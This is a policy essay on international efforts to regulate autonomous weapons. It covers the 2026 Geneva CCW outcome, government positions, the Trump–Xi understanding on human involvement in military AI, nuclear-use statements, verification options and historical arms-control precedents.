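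| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Supporters of a treaty kept offering weaker texts, while the Russian delegation could not promise anything in return and only had to wait for the next offer. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, which Stanciuc cites, that the supporters had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 in the morning.

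Under the deal, the Group of Governmental Experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will again decide by consensus. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the deal a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which campaigners treated as the main defeat, probably matters less than they think. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But that mandate called for a convention from the start, whereas the Geneva text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and no longer mentions prohibitions. Russia or the United States can therefore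 accept two years of drafting and still refuse a treaty at the end.

### Where the governments stood

Russia argued in Geneva, as it had for years, that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Their account is second-hand, but all of these countries except Turkey were already on the campaigners' January list of governments opposed to a ban.

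EU members were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had helped propose the protocol. France wanted a "hybrid document" with some binding parts, which is close to Friday night's wording. Germany supported an "international instrument" but not necessarily a binding one.

China's role is less clear. The ban it says it supports would cover few real weapons, and journalists covering the conference blame Russia and the United States and hardly mention China. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet if it expects another government to block it, so there may be more opponents than the known objectors.

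Ukraine has good reason to avoid new limits while it uses drones to hold off a larger army. It abstained, along with Poland and the Baltic states, when a General Assembly committee voted in November 2024 on a resolution to hold consultations about autonomous weapons. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against it.

All seven governments that proposed the protocol hold competitive elections, so democracy may help explain who led the push for a treaty. But most of the known objectors also hold competitive elections, so democracy does not explain the resistance. The sponsors mostly lack the objectors' advanced arms industries and dangerous neighbours, so they would give up little by accepting a limit on autonomous weapons.

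Pakistan fits neither explanation well. Its army has often ruled the country and it faces a stronger rival in India, yet it has called for a ban since 2013. It told the conference that the decision would determine whether the convention was credible. Perhaps a state that expects to lose a race for a new technology would rather nobody had it. Poland and Estonia are in a similar position but seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion.

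A government's position can also change without a change in its constitution. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution under Biden and against the follow-up resolution a year later under Trump.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, while the Geneva delegates were putting brackets around their text. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

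The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and ensure it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, does not say whether Trump agreed, and does not mention the military. The two accounts are compatible, because Xi could have said both things in a long meeting. But if an American diplomat later accused China of breaking the agreement, China could point out that it had never published one.

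Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a person must take part in every military decision, a drone may not choose which tank to attack, but if a person is needed only to launch major operations, the drone may choose freely once a general has started the offensive. The American attack on Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, would fully comply with the second standard, since people ordered the campaign and apparently approved the target.

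The word "involved" is just as vague. It could describe a commander who spends an hour on a decision or an officer who taps a phone every thirty seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation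 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An understanding between two presidents suits the Trump administration's position because it creates no institution and no duty to report to anyone.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they made a narrower promise, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their own summaries of the meeting, so both are on record, whereas China did not go on record in the same way after Shenzhen.

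The promise was probably easy to make because decisions to use nuclear weapons are extremely rare, leaders in both countries already wanted to keep those decisions for themselves, and neither country had to give up a weapon it planned to build. The Shenzhen understanding extends to ordinary warfare, where armies make thousands of decisions a day and have strong reasons to automate some of them. This may be why nobody has written it down as clearly.

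Even the nuclear statement leaves much unresolved. It covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the software that warns of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond may have little information besides that software's output. It is also unclear whether the statement rules out a system like the Soviet Perimeter, since a government could argue that people made the decision when they switched it on.

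Russia took no part in the Lima statement, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three issued a declaration whose text appears in The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev first used that phrase together in 1985. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, so the phrase has not been a reliable sign of restraint. The three governments now plan to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Those talks would be an obvious place to ask Russia to make the promise China made in Lima.

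### Inspecting a drone

Nuclear treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's declared missiles, bombers and warheads. Missile silos also take years to build and cannot be quickly converted to other uses.

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every drone strike. Inspectors examining a drone would find the same camera, processor and radio whether it needed approval for every shot or for none. Even a drone that takes over only to complete an attack, after its pilot has chosen the target, carries most of what it would need to choose targets itself.

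The inspectors could ask to see the software, but few armies would agree, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. Cryptography could partly solve this problem. A neutral laboratory could examine the approved program once and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then check that the software on the drones in the depot has the same fingerprint, without reading the program.

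Inspectors could check a random sample of drones instead of every one. If an army has 2,000 drones and has secretly changed 5 percent of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one changed drone. But the army could install the approved program before the inspectors arrive and replace it after they leave, which may take a few minutes per drone. The temptation to do this is greatest in wartime, when no army will admit inspectors to its front line.

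### What governments could check instead

Some other limits, such as testing requirements, are easier to check because they leave evidence outside the software. A government could show foreign observers how it tests a weapon, much as European states have long invited each other to watch military exercises. The observers might see whether a drone stops when it loses its signal, or how it responds to an ambulance parked among tanks. They could not be sure the army would field the same version, but the demonstration would show that a safer version exists. The government would then find it harder to claim later that no such safeguard was possible.

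Logs could help investigators after something has gone wrong. Each drone unit might record who chose a target, when, and what the software recommended, and send a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's records to a neutral body every night, while keeping the records themselves secret. If a drone hit a hospital, investigators could ask for that day's log and use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed it since. A government could still refuse to hand over the log, or never have recorded the strike, but an army that claims to have careful procedures would have trouble explaining either.

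Treaty caps on numbers are useful only for large systems that satellites can count, such as uncrewed ships, big aircraft and launch sites. A factory in an ordinary warehouse can make thousands of small attack drones that satellites cannot count.

Notifying a rival of incidents requires the least trust, because the state that reports the incident usually benefits too. If an American drone boat malfunctions and rams a Chinese patrol vessel, Washington will want Beijing to believe that nobody ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The channel Washington and Beijing announced in September could do the same for AI, once they decide what counts as an incident. A government that ordered an attack could still call it a malfunction, but logs would help expose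 the false claim.

None of these measures would prove that a person approves every strike, but they would give rivals some information about each other's conduct. In the race models, that can be enough to make mutual restraint possible. American and Chinese researchers have also worked on practical steps, including in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

### Lasers, balloons and anthrax

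Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before armies used it widely. The usual example is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. China had been offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, dropped its objection that year and cancelled one of its own laser weapons. All the main military powers later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale with such weapons since.

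The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections and seems to show that a ban can work without them, but armies gave up little by accepting it. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and dazzle sensors, and soldiers had many other weapons for stopping an enemy. The injury was also easy to picture, and campaigners compared blinding with poison gas. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies, and there is no agreement on what is wrong with them. The objection is also harder to picture, because a drone that chooses its own target leaves the same wreckage as one with a pilot.

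Aerial bombing is perhaps the closer comparison. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years. Balloons were inaccurate, so governments gave up little by agreeing, and delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected a better airship soon. When governments tried to renew it in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful and several major powers did not join. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

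The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse warning, because the Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 convention that banned the weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

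The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union hid weapons laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. Hiding a change in a drone's software would be far easier, so a ban on autonomous weapons with no checks would deserve even less trust.

Regime type matters here, though it did not in the Geneva voting. No Soviet newspaper could investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk. A democracy that secretly broke a treaty on autonomous weapons would risk exposure by leakers, legislators and reporters, who act as unofficial inspectors for its rivals. That makes its promise more believable, but a democratic government may also fear being the only side that has to keep its word. This fear is a serious objection to such treaties, and it applies most to limits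 that nobody can check.

### A treaty without the main powers

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done this with other weapons. After the CCW produced weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they signed it in Ottawa the following year. More than 160 states eventually joined. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty in 2013 at a conference that required consensus, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3.

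A separate treaty could have stricter terms, because the governments that want one would not have to bargain with those that don't. Unlike a CCW protocol, it could also ban governments from using armed robots against crowds in peacetime. Many of its likely members have police forces that might otherwise buy such robots within a few years.

The obvious objection is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would stay out of such a treaty, as all five stayed out of the landmine ban. A treaty among states that never planned to build the weapons would do little to restrain those that did. It might also do harm if its signatories lost interest in the CCW, the one negotiation the main military powers attend.

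Supporters reply that a treaty can influence governments that never join. After the Ottawa treaty banned landmines, few countries openly exported them, and the United States restricted its own use of them for years. China joined the arms trade treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote to adopt it. A ban on autonomous weapons could discourage banks from financing them and allies from hosting them.

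Recent events have weakened that case. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. They are democracies with free newspapers and strong courts, and most had kept the treaty for well over a decade. If fear of a rival outside a treaty can make members leave over a weapon as old as the landmine, it could do so more easily over weapons that armies expect to decide the next war.

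A treaty might last longer if it banned only weapons that its members could manage without, even in a war with a stronger neighbour. Weapons that select people as targets are one candidate, since a country facing an invasion has more use for drones that hunt tanks, artillery and other drones. Such a treaty would leave most military autonomy unrestricted but would still ban robots that guard a palace by targeting people.
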